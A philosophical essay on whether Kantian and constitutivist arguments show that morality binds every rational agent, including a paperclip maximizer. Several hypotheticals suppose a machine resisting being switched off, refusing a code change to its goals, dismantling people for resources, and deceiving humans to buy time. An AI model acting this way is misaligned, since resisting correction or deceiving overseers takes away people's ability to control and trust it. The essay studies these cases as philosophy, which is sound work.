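dspeyer did not immediately see how to get anything interesting about morality out of this approach. TheAncientGeek was more hopeful, and argued that agents who live in a society, can hurt or please each other, and have to share limited resources would need morality in a broad sense. That is plausible for agents of roughly equal strength, but another commenter noted that it works only while each agent has about as much power as an ordinary citizen. Suppose a machine can get 100 tons of steel by trading with its neighbors, or 1,000 tons by taking over their mines and losing 50 tons in the process. It needs the rules of fair trade only if the neighbors can raise that loss above 900 tons. So the need to function yields advice about getting along with anyone strong enough to retaliate. Much of everyday morality has that content, but a Kantian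 wants the duty to hold even when the neighbors are helpless.

### The dilemma

A mind has thin rationality if it is coherent, learns from evidence and is good at achieving its goals, so a paperclip maximizer can have it. Bostrom's argument about AI relies on roughly this sense of "rational". If the Kantian means thin rationality, then "morality binds every rational agent" is an ambitious claim, because it implies that the paperclip maximizer makes a mistake *in reasoning* when it turns people into paperclips. The claim might be true, but until someone proves it, the machine looks like a counterexample.

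The Kantian could instead mean thick rationality, which includes responding to moral reasons. The paperclip maximizer is then no counterexample, because it isn't rational. But the claim becomes rather like "every punctual person arrives on time", which can't be refuted by pointing to someone who is late and gives that person no new information. The claim still has some content, because it assumes that there are moral reasons to respond to. If there are none, thick rationality adds nothing to thin rationality.

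In the November thread, TheAncientGeek argued that a successful general AI would be intelligent, therefore rational, and therefore persuadable. A commenter called nshepperd objected that "rational" can mean "effective" or "like a human", but not both, and accused TheAncientGeek of using one meaning to show that the AI is rational and the other to conclude that it is persuadable. TheAncientGeek answered that the word could mean both, since some humans are effective. The reply was that some quadrilaterals are squares, but this doesn't prove that the area of every quadrilateral is the square of its side. Similarly, the existence of effective humans doesn't show that every effective agent is like a human. I think this objection to the argument is right, whether or not the argument's conclusion is true.

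### Could thick rationality stand on its own?

The Kantian's best way to avoid circularity is to justify thick rationality without assuming morality. One attempt in the November thread appealed to ordinary speech. People do not usually consider the obsessive pursuit of an arbitrary goal fully sane, and they have names for it such as "monomania". But a man who spends every waking hour on his stamp collection worries us partly because he also wants friends, sleep and a job, and is losing them. The paperclip maximizer wants only paperclips, so it neglects none of its own goals.

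A more promising attempt starts from minds that nearly everyone already calls unreasonable. The believer in the monkey is coherent, and so, perhaps, is a mind that expects the opposite of whatever has happened before. Asked why it keeps reasoning in a way that never works, such a mind answers, in Yudkowsky's joke, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Anyone who says these minds reason badly is applying a standard beyond coherence. A commenter in the November thread asked why we should expect all rational agents to share one correct prior while each keeps its own goals. If reason can criticize a coherent mind's starting beliefs, the Kantian may ask why it can't also criticize that mind's ends.

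The usual answer is that bad priors get a mind into trouble and odd goals do not. A mind that wrongly expects poison to be safe drinks it and dies, whereas a paperclip maximizer gets its paperclips. The difference is real, but as one commenter observed, minds that reason backwards would do very well in a world that worked backwards, so we rely on our own expectations about the world when we predict that they will fail in this one. Still, people who disagree completely about ethics can agree that the backwards mind keeps losing its bets, while they have no comparable way to agree that the paperclip maximizer has the wrong goal.

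It seems reasonable to criticize some ends without appealing to morality. Suppose a man would accept a day of agony in his right hand to avoid a pinprick in his left. He knows that pain feels the same in both hands, expects no other consequences, and has consistent preferences. He is thinly rational, yet most people would say that he has a strong reason to choose the pinprick and is failing to see it. If they are right, some reasons do not depend on what an agent wants, and a definition of rationality that includes responding to such reasons is more than a device for winning arguments about ethics.

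That would answer the charge that thick rationality is arbitrary, but most of the argument would still be missing. Someone who doubts that such reasons exist can say that the man is merely very unusual. Even if he has a reason to avoid his own agony, we would need a further argument to show that he has a reason to spare a stranger from agony, and another to show that a machine that may feel no pain at all has that reason too.

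## How do Kantians argue that morality binds every rational agent?

Kant, in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), says that the command not to lie is valid for all rational beings, not only humans. So he can't rest his argument on sympathy, or on anything else that a rational being might lack. If the paperclip maximizer is a rational agent, his argument has to cover it even though it isn't human.

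### Commands with and without a condition

Kant calls an imperative hypothetical if it requires an action only as a means to something the agent wants. A doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are "of equal worth" insofar as each achieves its aim perfectly. Kant thinks it is easy to see why such imperatives bind, since anyone who wills an end also wills the indispensable means within their power, insofar as they are rational. A poisoner who intends to kill but won't buy any poison has gone wrong by his own standards, but the instruction to buy it no longer binds him if he gives up the murder.

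A categorical imperative would bind agents whatever their ends. Kant argued that we can work out its content before we know whether there is one. The content of a hypothetical imperative depends on the agent's end, but a categorical imperative has no such condition. All that remains, he says, is that the agent's maxim must conform to a law, and a law holds for everyone. A maxim is the principle a person acts on, such as "When I am short of money, I will sell something I own". So the one categorical imperative is to act only on maxims that you can at the same time will to be universal laws.

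Kantians say the moral law is an imperative only for finite, imperfect rational beings, such as humans. Humans have inclinations that pull against reason, so the law appears to them as something they ought to follow. God's will would follow the same law, but "the ought is out of place here", because such a will never inclines toward anything else.

Kant says that everything in nature works according to laws, but only a rational being can act according to its *idea* of a law. A stone falls without any idea of gravity, so it has no will. It is less clear whether the paperclip maximizer has one. It does not automatically do what is right, and it seems to consult a principle when it chooses, which is to do whatever leads to the most paperclips. If consulting a principle is enough for having a will, the imperative applies to the machine. If having a will also involves being able to ask whether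 to adopt the principle, we would need to know more about how the machine works to tell whether the imperative applies.

### The lying promise

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs to borrow money and knows he can't repay it. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to repay it by a certain date. His maxim is that whenever he believes he is short of money, he will borrow some and promise to repay it, knowing that he never will.

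Kant asks us to imagine this maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone who feels short of money makes false promises to repay a loan. Nobody would believe these promises, so the man's promise would not get him the loan. He is therefore trying to get money by a false promise while willing a world in which false promises get nobody any money.

Suppose a man borrows $100 on a promise he does not intend to keep, in a town where 95 of every 100 borrowers repay. Lenders accept his promise only because most borrowers are honest. Kant objects that the man exempts himself from a rule he needs others to follow. If everyone did the same, lending would collapse, which would be bad for the town, but Kant's objection does not rest on that harm.

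Other maxims fail in a different way. Kant imagines a comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone in trouble. Kant admits that the human race could survive if everybody lived like this. But he thinks the man can't *will* such a world, because he may one day need help himself and would have left himself no hope of getting it.

Kant also states the imperative as a requirement to treat humanity, by which he means rational nature, always as an end and never merely as a means. The lying borrower uses the lender merely as a means, because the scheme works only while the lender misunderstands it, and so the lender could not agree to how he is being treated.

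A standard objection to the universal law test is that people can cheat by describing their maxims narrowly. If the man's maxim is to make false promises only on Tuesdays to lenders called Sophie, promising would survive as a practice even if everyone acted on it. Kantians answer that the test applies to the principle he is really acting on. He would lie just as readily on a Wednesday, so Tuesday and Sophie are not part of that principle. That seems right about this man, but Kantians still need a good account of how to identify someone's real maxim.

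### Paperclips and magnets

In the May 2013 LessWrong discussion, the critic's opponent offered a counterexample to the categorical imperative. An agent could prefer to make as many paperclips as possible while all other agents make as many magnets as possible. The opponent said this agent should break the categorical imperative, because what it wants to do differs from what it wants others to do.

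But Kant's test allows an agent to want others to do something different. A woman who wants to be a dentist would probably hate a world in which everyone was a dentist, since nobody would bake bread. Her maxim is more like "I will take up useful work that suits me", and she can happily will that everyone do that. The machine's maxim might similarly be to make whatever it most wants to make, from materials that nobody else has a claim to. If everyone acted on that maxim, the machine might be disappointed that so few of its neighbors chose magnets, but it could still make its paperclips. The lying borrower's plan, by contrast, could not work at all if everyone acted on his maxim.

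The critic also answered that the categorical imperative is essentially the demand to act on reasons, not a demand that everyone do what you want done. Reasons apply equally to all reasoners. If two detectives have exactly the same evidence that the butler did it, one of them can't coherently think that she has reason to believe it and her colleague has none. Likewise, if an agent thinks it has a reason to do something, and that reason doesn't refer to its preferences, it must think that any other agent in its position has the same reason.

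That is plausible, but the machine can reply that all its reasons *do* refer to its preferences. It could even endorse the universal principle that every agent has reason to do whatever best serves its own goals. Then humans have an excellent reason to switch the machine off, and it has an excellent reason to stop them. The machine can consistently accept both, just as a chess player can accept that her opponent has good reason to attack her king.

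The opponent also complained of having no incentive to follow the categorical imperative. This would not have moved Kant, who concedes in the *Groundwork* that no interest drives him to obey the moral law, because an imperative that depended on such an interest would be hypothetical. Asking what the machine would gain by obeying assumes that all its reasons depend on its goals, which Kant denies.

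A more serious case for Kant is a machine whose maxim is to dismantle anyone whose iron it can use, whenever it is strong enough to do so. If this became a universal law, something stronger might dismantle the machine. But suppose the machine would gain 900 tons of iron by following the maxim, and it estimates a one in a thousand chance that a stronger being will take 10,000 tons from it. Its expected loss is 10 tons, so it could will the law and still expect to come out 890 tons ahead.

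Although Kant would say that the universal law test isn't meant to be a calculation of advantage, the comfortable man in his own example can't will a world without help because he may need help himself. A nearly invulnerable machine has much less to fear from such a world. The formula of humanity more directly forbids dismantling people, but it rests on the claim that every rational being exists as an end in itself. Kant calls this claim a postulate at that point and promises to support it in the last part of the *Groundwork*.

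An agent that wants itself to make paperclips and everyone else to make magnets does not refute Kant. But Kant still has to show that this agent has any reasons that do not depend on its goals, and that other agents' lives and purposes give it such reasons.

### Freedom and the moral law

Kant admits that the first two parts of the *Groundwork* only show what duty would require if there were such a thing. In the third part, he starts from freedom and tries to prove that duty exists.

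A will is a power to bring things about, and Kant calls it free if it can act without outside causes determining it. He counts the agent's own desires among these outside causes. He thinks every cause acts according to some law, so a free will must have a law. Nothing outside a free will can impose this law, so the will must give it to itself. Because desires can't supply its content, the law can only be to act on maxims that could be universal laws. Kant concludes that "a free will and a will under moral laws are the same".

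Kant argues that rational beings have to regard themselves as free when they decide what to do, and that this is enough for the laws of freedom to bind them. He does not try to prove that they are free. They have to regard themselves as free, he says, because nobody can consciously reason while thinking that something else is steering their judgment. Suppose a woman adds up a restaurant bill, gets $70, and then learns that a chip in her brain makes her say "$70" whenever she sees a bill. She can no longer treat the figure as her own conclusion, and will have to check it some other way.

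Kant could therefore accept Yudkowsky's premise that every decision is an event in some mechanism. He says that all human actions, considered as events in nature, have natural causes. Even if we could trace a mind's choices to its transistors, or to a little grey man, that would not settle how the mind must think of itself while choosing.

Kant then notices what looks like a circle in his own argument. We assume that we are free so that we can think of ourselves as subject to moral laws, and then say that we are subject to moral laws because we are free. He answers that we can consider ourselves from two standpoints. As things that we perceive, we belong to the world of the senses and obey natural laws. As reasoners, we produce ideas that go beyond anything the senses could give us, so we count ourselves as members of what he calls the world of understanding. If we were only reasoners, we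 would always act morally. But we also have desires, so morality is something we *ought* to follow. As confirmation, Kant says that even the worst scoundrel wishes he were honest and kind when he is shown examples of honesty and kindness.

Kant's scoundrel, who wishes he were moral, is poor evidence about a machine that may have no such wish. The step from thinking freely to willing freely is a deeper problem. A paperclip maximizer designing a factory has to treat its calculations as responses to the evidence, not as rigged outputs, but it doesn't follow that it must regard its *goal* as something it could set aside. A defender of Kant can say that choosing a plan also involves judging that the plan is worth carrying out. But the machine might only be judging that the plan would produce the most paperclips, without asking whether paperclips are worth producing.

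### The fact of reason

Allison's *The fact of reason and the deduction of freedom* (2012) reports a general consensus that Kant's attempt to derive the moral law from freedom in the *Groundwork* failed, though people tend to see it as a step in the right direction. Three years after the *Groundwork*, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant stopped trying to derive morality from freedom and said instead that a law of practical reason proves that freedom is real.

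Kant imagines a man whose prince orders him to give false evidence against an honorable person, and threatens to hang him if he refuses. The man may not dare to say that he would refuse, but he will admit that he *could*, because he is aware that he ought to. Darwall explains in *History of Modern Ethics* that Kant calls this awareness of the moral law the "fact of reason", and that without it we would not know we were free.

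Allison notes that philosophers have received this appeal even less warmly than the earlier derivation. Some commentators have seen it as a retreat into dogmatism. Bondarchuk (2018), in *Self-Consciousness in Kant's Moral Philosophy*, rejects this charge and argues that the appeal expresses the basic commitments of Kant's critical method. Schafer (2019), in *Kant*, defends Kant differently, arguing that he never meant his account of practical reason to answer every kind of moral skeptic. On Schafer's reading, we know what practical reason is *through* our consciousness of the moral law, so Kant was not trying to explain to a doubter why anyone should be moral.

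This makes Kant's mature view easier to defend, but less useful against Yudkowsky. The man facing the gallows already knows that he ought not to lie. If a machine has never been aware of any such requirement, Kant's argument gives it no premise from which to discover one. Saying that such a machine lacks practical reason brings back the worry about circularity. Kant could say instead that the machine must be aware of the moral law at some level, but this would be hard to check, and nothing in the machine's behavior suggests that it is.

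### From reflection to the value of humanity

The most influential modern attempt to do better is by the American philosopher Christine Korsgaard. Her book *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), based on a series of lectures, starts from the fact that human minds are reflective. Other animals, she says, attend to the world and act on their desires, but a human being can step back from a desire and ask whether it is really a reason to act. Someone who has asked this can't go on until she has an answer, so she needs reasons. For Korsgaard, to call a desire a reason is to say that it has survived this scrutiny.

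Korsgaard agrees with Kant that a reflective agent needs some law by which to choose, and that nothing outside the agent can supply it. But she distinguishes two requirements that she thinks Kant conflated. She uses "categorical imperative" for the requirement to act only on maxims you could will as laws, and "moral law" for the stronger requirement to act on maxims that all rational beings could agree to act on together. Kant's argument from freedom establishes at most the categorical imperative, because it doesn't settle whom the law has to cover. Someone could make it a law to follow the desire of the moment, or to serve her own interests over a whole lifetime.

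This is a large concession, because a machine could apparently also make maximizing paperclips its law. Korsgaard addresses this problem with the idea of a practical identity, a description under which people value themselves and find their lives worth living. A person might be a mother, a psychiatrist and a Catholic, and each of these identities gives her reasons and obligations. As a psychiatrist, she has an obligation not to reveal her patients' secrets, and if she did so for money she might say she couldn't live with herself.

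People can lose or reject most of their identities, but according to Korsgaard they need at least one, because without it they would have no reasons to act. This need comes from being human, that is, from being a reflective animal that needs reasons, and not from a particular identity such as being a psychiatrist or a Catholic. So anyone who treats a particular identity as a source of reasons must, on reflection, also value the humanity that makes her need one. In Korsgaard's view, that gives her a moral identity.

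Many readers have resisted this last step. Korsgaard (2021) reports two of their doubts in *Valuing Our Humanity*. They did not see why the condition of all value must itself be valuable, or why someone could not value only their *own* humanity. The first doubt is intuitive, since we need light to enjoy a painting, but it doesn't follow that the light is beautiful.

Korsgaard now answers that she doesn't need the general principle. She says that to value people is to treat the things they care about as worth pursuing, so if you treat your own interests as worth pursuing simply because they are yours, you already value yourself. This is a good answer for someone who takes a day off to go fishing and thinks that wanting to go is reason enough. It works less well for someone who fights to save a forest and would say that the forest matters whether or not she cares about it. The paperclip maximizer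 is an even harder case. It would melt itself down to make more paperclips, so it does not seem to pursue them because they matter to *it*.

In *Constitutivism and Transcendental Practical Philosophy*, Baiasu (2016) examines whether Korsgaard can get such a strong conclusion from such weak premises. He quotes Eric Wiland's joke comparing philosophers who extract reasons from agency to people who claim to pull rabbits out of hats. Baiasu thinks Korsgaard's starting point is sound, but he distinguishes having the capacity to reflect from valuing it, since a person can have the capacity without ever acknowledging its value. He concludes that her argument needs more work, and that making it succeed might commit her to metaphysical views she would rather avoid.

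Korsgaard thinks that alien scientists would share our most general ideas of right and good, because doing science involves asking what one ought to believe. In her view, they would be rational and social beings with problems somewhat like ours, even if they solved them differently. But a paperclip maximizer might do excellent science without being social, and it might never ask what it ought to want, even though it asks what it ought to believe.

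### From my reasons to yours

Korsgaard holds that every reflective agent must value its own humanity. Even if she is right, it does not follow, as she admits, that consistency requires each of us to value everyone else's humanity too. Consistency may force me to grant that your humanity gives *you* reasons, just as mine gives me reasons, but it does not force me to treat your reasons as mine. We could each have our own reasons and be permanently at odds.

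Korsgaard's solution is to deny that reasons are private. She borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that there could not be a language that only one person could possibly understand. If a word meant whatever sensation made me feel like saying it, I could never use it wrongly, and then it would mean nothing. She thinks reasons are like meanings. An agent must be able to fail to follow a reason, and if I can bind myself by it, I must be able to bind someone else in the same way.

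She supports this with everyday examples. If I call your name in the street, you can walk on only by ignoring me, and you will probably feel that you owe me an excuse. If a student asks for a meeting and you settle on three o'clock tomorrow, it is natural to say that the two of you reasoned together to a single decision, rather than that each of you privately consulted your own interests and then announced the result.

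In Korsgaard's main example, a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The stranger realizes that he would resent it and would think the other person had an obligation to stop. He would think so simply because he is a person, and you are a person too, so he has an obligation to stop tormenting you. Korsgaard says he could avoid this conclusion only by hearing your words as mere noise, which nobody who knows the language can do.

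Critics who think of reasons as private will say that this describes only how easily humans influence one another. Korsgaard anticipates that reply and answers it with the torment example. The example is persuasive about most people, but understanding a reason still seems different from sharing it. A burglar who reads a note saying "Please don't take the ring, it was my grandmother's" understands why the owner wants to keep it, but may treat the note as evidence that the ring is valuable rather than as a reason to leave it.

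The paperclip maximizer could understand us in the same way. If we asked how it would like being dismantled, it could truthfully say that this would reduce the number of paperclips and that it would try to prevent it. It would not have to resent this or think that anyone had wronged it. Korsgaard's argument applies only to an agent that already makes claims on others, and a machine could defend itself effectively without making any.

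### Action as making oneself one

In *Self-constitution*, Korsgaard (2009) later tried to derive the principles of practical reason from action itself. Hers is the best-known version of constitutivism, the view that norms follow from what it is to be an agent or to act. A house is something that provides shelter, so one with a leaking roof is bad by a standard that comes with being a house. Similarly, she thinks an action is something by which a person makes herself into a unified agent, so an action that fails to do this is defective.

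A man might set out for the library, turn aside when he smells bread, and then follow a passing dog. If he treats each impulse as a reason for that moment only, his choosing is no different from being moved by his impulses. Korsgaard argues that to act at all, he must follow principles that apply beyond the present case. He must be able to share reasons with himself from one moment to the next, much as he shares them with other people.

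According to *Critical Notice of Christine M. Korsgaard Self-Constitution*, she has to establish that the principles of practical reason are part of what it is to be an agent, and that they entail the principles of morality. She also has to explain how anyone can then act immorally. The comparison with the leaking house, which is still a house, answers the last question. But the reviewer finds her notion of a unified agent problematic, and the paperclip maximizer shows one reason to worry about it. The machine is more unified than any human being. It follows one principle in every case and never wavers, so if unity were all that agency required, it would be a model agent. To reach morality, Korsgaard still needs her claim that reasons can't be private. (David Enoch has a different objection, which is that someone might not care about being an agent in the first place.)

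### Gewirth's steps

Alan Gewirth, another American philosopher, tried to get from action to morality by avoiding contradiction alone. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that any agent must accept the following steps, each from its own point of view:

1. I am acting for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, at least by my own standards, since I am trying to achieve it.
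3. I can't achieve this purpose, or purposes in general, without freedom and well-being. (Well-being includes life, health, and whatever else successful action normally needs.)
4. So I must regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods, which I must have.
5. So I must hold that I have a right to them, and that others ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. The reason I have this right is simply that I am an agent with purposes.
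7. So I must accept that every agent with purposes has the same right.

Gewirth concluded that all agents must respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as their own. His argument is useful here because he did not assume that the purpose in step 1 is actually good. A paperclip maximizer has a purpose, ranks it above everything else, and needs working machinery and freedom of movement to pursue it. It could easily accept the first four steps.

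Most critics object to step 5, where a need becomes a right. Gewirth replies that an agent who denies having the right must accept that other people may take away its freedom. But in step 4 the agent accepted that it *must* have that freedom, so it would be contradicting itself.

However, "must" seems to change its meaning between step 4, where it expresses what the agent needs for its own purposes, and step 5, where it expresses a requirement on other people. Suppose two strangers are in the water after a shipwreck, with one life jacket floating between them. Each must have it to survive, and each will swim for it as hard as possible. Yet each can think, without contradicting himself, that the other does nothing wrong by trying to get there first.

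A defender might point out that agents can't give up their need for freedom as they can give up an ordinary goal, because they need freedom for every goal. This explains why an agent will always want others to stay out of its way, but it doesn't show that the agent has a right to this. The swimmers can't give up their need for air either, and that need gives neither of them a right to the jacket.

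The move from step 5 to step 7 is stronger than it may look. The machine might say that it has rights because it makes paperclips, and that humans have none because they don't. Gewirth would answer that if someone reprogrammed it to make magnets, it would need freedom just as much and would have to claim the same right, so the right can't depend on making paperclips. If the machine claimed a *right* to its freedom, it would struggle to deny us one. But it can get everything it wants by predicting what people will do and preventing them from interfering, without claiming any rights.

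Korsgaard groups Gewirth's argument with others that rely on consistency, and cites Bernard Williams's criticism of it. She thinks that even if such arguments worked, they would show only that I have an obligation *to myself* to respect you, whereas she wants to show that I have an obligation to you.

### Velleman's more modest version

David Velleman, whom Schafer ranks just behind Korsgaard in linking Kant with constitutivism, makes a much weaker claim. He thinks that action aims at self-understanding. People tend to do what would make sense to them, given their idea of who they are and what they want, and a reason for an action is something that helps it make sense. A man who thinks of himself as a loyal friend will be puzzled if he betrays one. Because we also have to make sense to the people we live with, we have some reason to be honest and to treat similar cases alike. In Velleman's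 view, this pushes us toward morality without guaranteeing that every agent has a conclusive reason to be moral. Critics doubt that all action has this aim, since a hungry person seems to eat to stop being hungry, not to understand herself. Velleman can answer that the aim usually stays in the background, as a driver's aim of staying on the road guides her steering while she thinks about dinner. But even if he is right, turning its neighbors into paperclips would make perfect sense to a machine that thinks of itself as a maker of paperclips.

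## Why must a being care about what agency requires?

In "Agency, Shmagency" (2006), David Enoch argued that even if moral norms follow from what it is to be an agent, as Korsgaard and Gewirth claim, a being could still ask why it should be an agent. He imagined a *shmagent*, which is very similar to an agent but lacks the aim that constitutivists say all agents have. If Korsgaard tells it that nothing can act without aiming to constitute itself, the shmagent answers, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." It is perfectly happy to perform "shmactions", which are like actions but lack this aim.

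Enoch compares agency to a game. Chess players have to try to checkmate their opponents, and the correct move is the one most likely to achieve that. Suppose the correct move is to advance your rook, but the building is about to collapse. Advancing the rook is still the correct move in chess, but you should run. The norms of chess give you reasons only if you have some reason to play. In Enoch's view, constitutivists likewise show only that *if* you have a reason to be an agent, you have a reason to do what agency requires.

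In this objection, Enoch assumes for the sake of argument that the constitutivist's account of agency is correct and that norms follow from it. He also accepts that there may be a reason to be an agent. But he says this reason would have to come from somewhere other than agency, so constitutivism can't fully explain what we ought to do.

### Asking from the inside

The usual reply is that nobody can stand outside agency in the way they can stand outside chess. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, points to two differences. One is that agency has the "largest jurisdiction". Playing chess and walking away from the board are both ways of acting, though walking away isn't a chess move. The other is that agency is closed under reflection. You can stop playing chess while you consider whether it is worth your time, but to consider whether you should be an agent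 is to weigh reasons for action, which only agents do.

A shmagent that really asks for a reason is already taking part in the practice it claims not to care about. If it only makes the right sounds, Ferrero thinks it is no more of a threat to constitutivism than a parrot making the same sounds. Velleman gave much the same answer in 2009, writing that a being without the aim of agency is not "in the business of practical reasoning" and so can't demand reasons for acting.

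Enoch also suggested that the shmagent might play the game of agency half-heartedly and under protest. A man forced to play chess at gunpoint can make only legal moves without caring whether he wins. But Ferrero says the man is still acting on purpose, to stay alive. He is pretending to play chess, but pretending is itself an action, so he isn't pretending to act.

Ferrero admits that this disarms the shmagent without refuting it. The argument shows that nobody can ask the question from outside agency, but agents can still ask whether they have a reason to be agents, and he does not promise that they do. An agent who discovered that there was no such reason couldn't quit on those grounds, because quitting for a reason would be an exercise of agency.

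### Does being stuck with a norm give it authority?

Enoch answers his critics in *Shmagency Revisited* (2010). He argues that the norms of agency may be just as arbitrary as the desires we happen to have, even if we can't escape them. As an example, he describes himself as a grudging patriot. He believes patriotism is morally unjustified, but the flag and the national anthem still move him, and he cares how his country's tennis team does in the Davis Cup. He has tried to stop caring and failed, but it doesn't follow that he should care.

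Enoch also thinks it doesn't matter whether anyone could consistently play the part of the shmagent. A philosopher might write a paper arguing that writing papers instead of books is intellectually corrupting. Her own position would be awkward, but if her argument were good, everyone else who writes papers would still have to address it. Enoch likewise uses the shmagent to express a doubt that agents can have about their own commitments.

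The patriot example shows that we can be stuck with a motive that has no authority. But Enoch criticizes his patriotism by appealing to other things he believes, such as that people in other countries matter just as much. A constitutivist can reply that nobody could criticize agency as a whole in this way, because any such criticism would be practical reasoning and would rely on agency's norms. The example of the paper is harder to dismiss, since agents might find that the norms of agency conflict with one another. Enoch has not identified such a conflict, though, and until someone does, the doubt remains rather abstract.

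In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) defends constitutivism but rejects the claim that agency is inescapable. He says it is easy to escape by falling asleep, taking a pill or getting hit by a bus. Korsgaard holds that we are condemned to act, since choosing not to act is itself an action. Silverstein replies that having to act before escaping agency doesn't make it inescapable, just as he can leave his office even though he must first do something in it, such as standing up.

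He then distinguishes two questions. When an *agent* asks whether to go on being one, the question is often ordinary. People ask it when they consider taking a nap or having a general anesthetic, and a soldier might ask it before jumping on a grenade to save his comrades. The norm of agency settles such questions, sometimes in favor of stopping. Suppose all action aims at the agent's own pleasure. If a patient would lose 50 units of pleasure by being awake during an operation and none by being asleep, then by that norm she should choose to be asleep. Her choice doesn't undermine the norm, because the norm is what makes sleep the right choice.

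Silverstein thinks that the question of whether to become an agent makes no sense when a *nonagent* asks it. Only agents can act for reasons, so only agents have reasons to act. Nobody wakes up for a reason, because a sleeper can't yet do anything for a reason. On Korsgaard's and Velleman's accounts, squirrels don't do anything for reasons either, so we can't sensibly ask what reasons a squirrel has. Enoch might say that shmagents instead have reasons for *shmaction*. Silverstein answers that Enoch could just as well say that rocks perform "ractions", and this would not show that there are reasons for raction.

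Silverstein thinks the authority of agency's norm comes from what a reason is. On his view, to be a reason for action *just is* to be a consideration suitably related to the aim that all actions share. If so, there is no further question about why agents should care about such considerations. But the identity needs support, since a nationalist could say that a reason just is whatever serves the nation and dismiss every doubter in the same way. Silverstein's claim is much more plausible, because reasons do seem to have something to do with reasoning. Still, someone could accept this general link and doubt that reasons depend on one particular aim, such as self-understanding.

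### One word for two kinds of agency

Several philosophers, including Kieran Setiya, have objected that the nature of action is too slim a basis for substantive norms. Silverstein treats this objection as separate from Enoch's. Strictly speaking it is, but the question of which kind of agency is inescapable connects them.

Ferrero argues that agency, in a very general sense, is inescapable. For him, an agent is a being that can shape its conduct in response to reasons, and can ask for and give reasons. Anyone who demands a reason to be an agent fits this description. But he concedes that this description may be too thin to yield any norms, and says that richer accounts, such as Korsgaard's or Velleman's, look like more plausible starting points.

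A person can apparently fit the general description without fitting the richer ones. A woman might ask for reasons, weigh them and act on them, but deny that she is trying to constitute or understand herself. She can ask why she should take up either aim without undermining her own question. Ferrero agrees that a shmagent of this sort makes an intelligible point, but he sees it as an objection to one account of agency, not to constitutivism in general.

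Critics have therefore accused constitutivists of equivocating, by using a minimal notion of agency to show that nobody can opt out of it and a richer notion to derive morality. In the LessWrong thread of November 2013, nshepperd made the same complaint about the word "rational". This seems to be the most serious unsolved problem in the debate. To solve it, a constitutivist would have to derive morality from the minimal notion, or else show that everyone who asks for reasons is also an agent in the richer sense.

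Michael Smith takes a different starting point, which Baiasu explains as analyzing an agent's reasons in terms of what that agent would desire if it functioned as well as possible. In *Constitutivism*, Enoch critically examines this view and says that, if Smith is right, it is better placed than earlier ones to answer the standard objections. For the paperclip maximizer, the result depends on what functioning well includes. If it means believing truths and satisfying one's desires, the idealized machine wants paperclips just as the real one does.

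*Agency as Normative Kind* (October 2025) argues that constitutivism collapses into Aristotelianism with new terminology. Aristotelians evaluate a thing as a member of its kind, as when we call a wolf defective because it can't hunt with its pack. If the relevant kind is *human being*, it is easier to see how norms could apply to us, but a machine that is superb at making paperclips may be an excellent specimen of its own kind. If the relevant kind is *agent*, we are back to asking what agency includes.

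### The paperclip maximizer as a shmagent

Computer scientists and economists generally use "agent" in a thinner sense than any of these philosophers, close to thin rationality. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a rational agent is standardly defined as one that acts as though it were maximizing expected utility, though people broadly agree that there is more to agency than this. For example, a paperclip maximizer would choose a 60 per cent chance of producing 1,000 paperclips, and otherwise none, over a certainty of producing 500, because the expected number is 600.

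*Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes a 2013 remark by Yudkowsky on how such a machine could work. A system predicts how many paperclips each action would lead to, and "hooking up that answer to motor output" makes the machine carry out the action with the highest number. This design doesn't require the machine to consider whether it has a reason to make paperclips.

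The description doesn't settle whether the machine is also an agent in a richer sense, one that asks for reasons and can question its own goal. If it is, it can't dismiss the norms of agency by declaring itself a shmagent. But the constitutivist still has to show what it is doing wrong when it turns people into paperclips, and replying to Enoch doesn't help with that. The constitutivist would need a successful derivation of morality, including the disputed step from valuing oneself to valuing others.

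If it isn't an agent in the richer sense, then on Silverstein's view it has no reason to spare us or to make paperclips. It doesn't engage in practical reasoning, so it makes no mistakes in it. Moral demands no more apply to it than to a squirrel. But unlike a squirrel, it can design a factory, foresee that we will object, and act to stop us from interfering.

Constitutivists do not seem to have had such a capable nonagent in mind. Ferrero wrote that something indifferent to agency's standards could appear to engage in anything like intentional action for long only under "extraordinary circumstances." Silverstein thought that a shmagent would at best resemble what Harry Frankfurt called a wanton, a creature with no identity apart from its desires.

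*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that AI systems based on optimization are nonagents of roughly this capable kind. They may refuse harmful requests, cite sources accurately and reason soundly, but the paper holds that they cannot be responsive to norms. It compares them to a recording played in a courtroom, which may produce the same words as a witness without being answerable to the norms of testimony. As evidence, it cites the systems' failures in novel contexts, under adversarial pressure, and when their objectives conflict. That evidence is weaker than the paper suggests, since human witnesses also go wrong under pressure. But if the conclusion is right, engineers now deliberately produce the close resemblance between agents and nonagents that Ferrero saw no reason to expect.

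Machines also cast doubt on the claim that no nonagent could consider becoming an agent. Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, agrees that it is self-defeating for agents to become shmagents, but objects that this reply ignores shmagents who consider whether to be agents. Suppose engineers offer the paperclip maximizer a change to its code that would make it an agent in the richer sense. It predicts that it will make 10 million paperclips if it refuses and 9 million if it accepts, so it refuses. Silverstein could say that it doesn't refuse *for a reason*, any more than a sleeper stays asleep for one. But the machine, unlike a sleeper, compares two futures and chooses between them. This looks a lot like deliberating, and a constitutivist who denies that it is needs to explain the difference.

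### Inescapable for whom?

The inescapability argument begins with someone who asks for a reason, so it applies to any person who raises Enoch's question. People ask for reasons all the time, and a human life without such questions is hard to imagine. But the argument doesn't apply to a system that pursues a goal without ever asking what reason it has to do so, as the paperclip maximizer may.

The machine might still *say* "Why should I spare you?", perhaps to keep us talking while it finishes a factory. Ferrero's argument about pretending would show that this makes it an agent only if it is really pretending, which is something one does on purpose. Something can deceive without pretending, as some orchids do when they attract pollinators by looking like female bees. The machine is more sophisticated than an orchid, but to decide whether it is enough like an actor, we would have to know whether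 its deception is an intentional action in the richer sense, which is the point in dispute.

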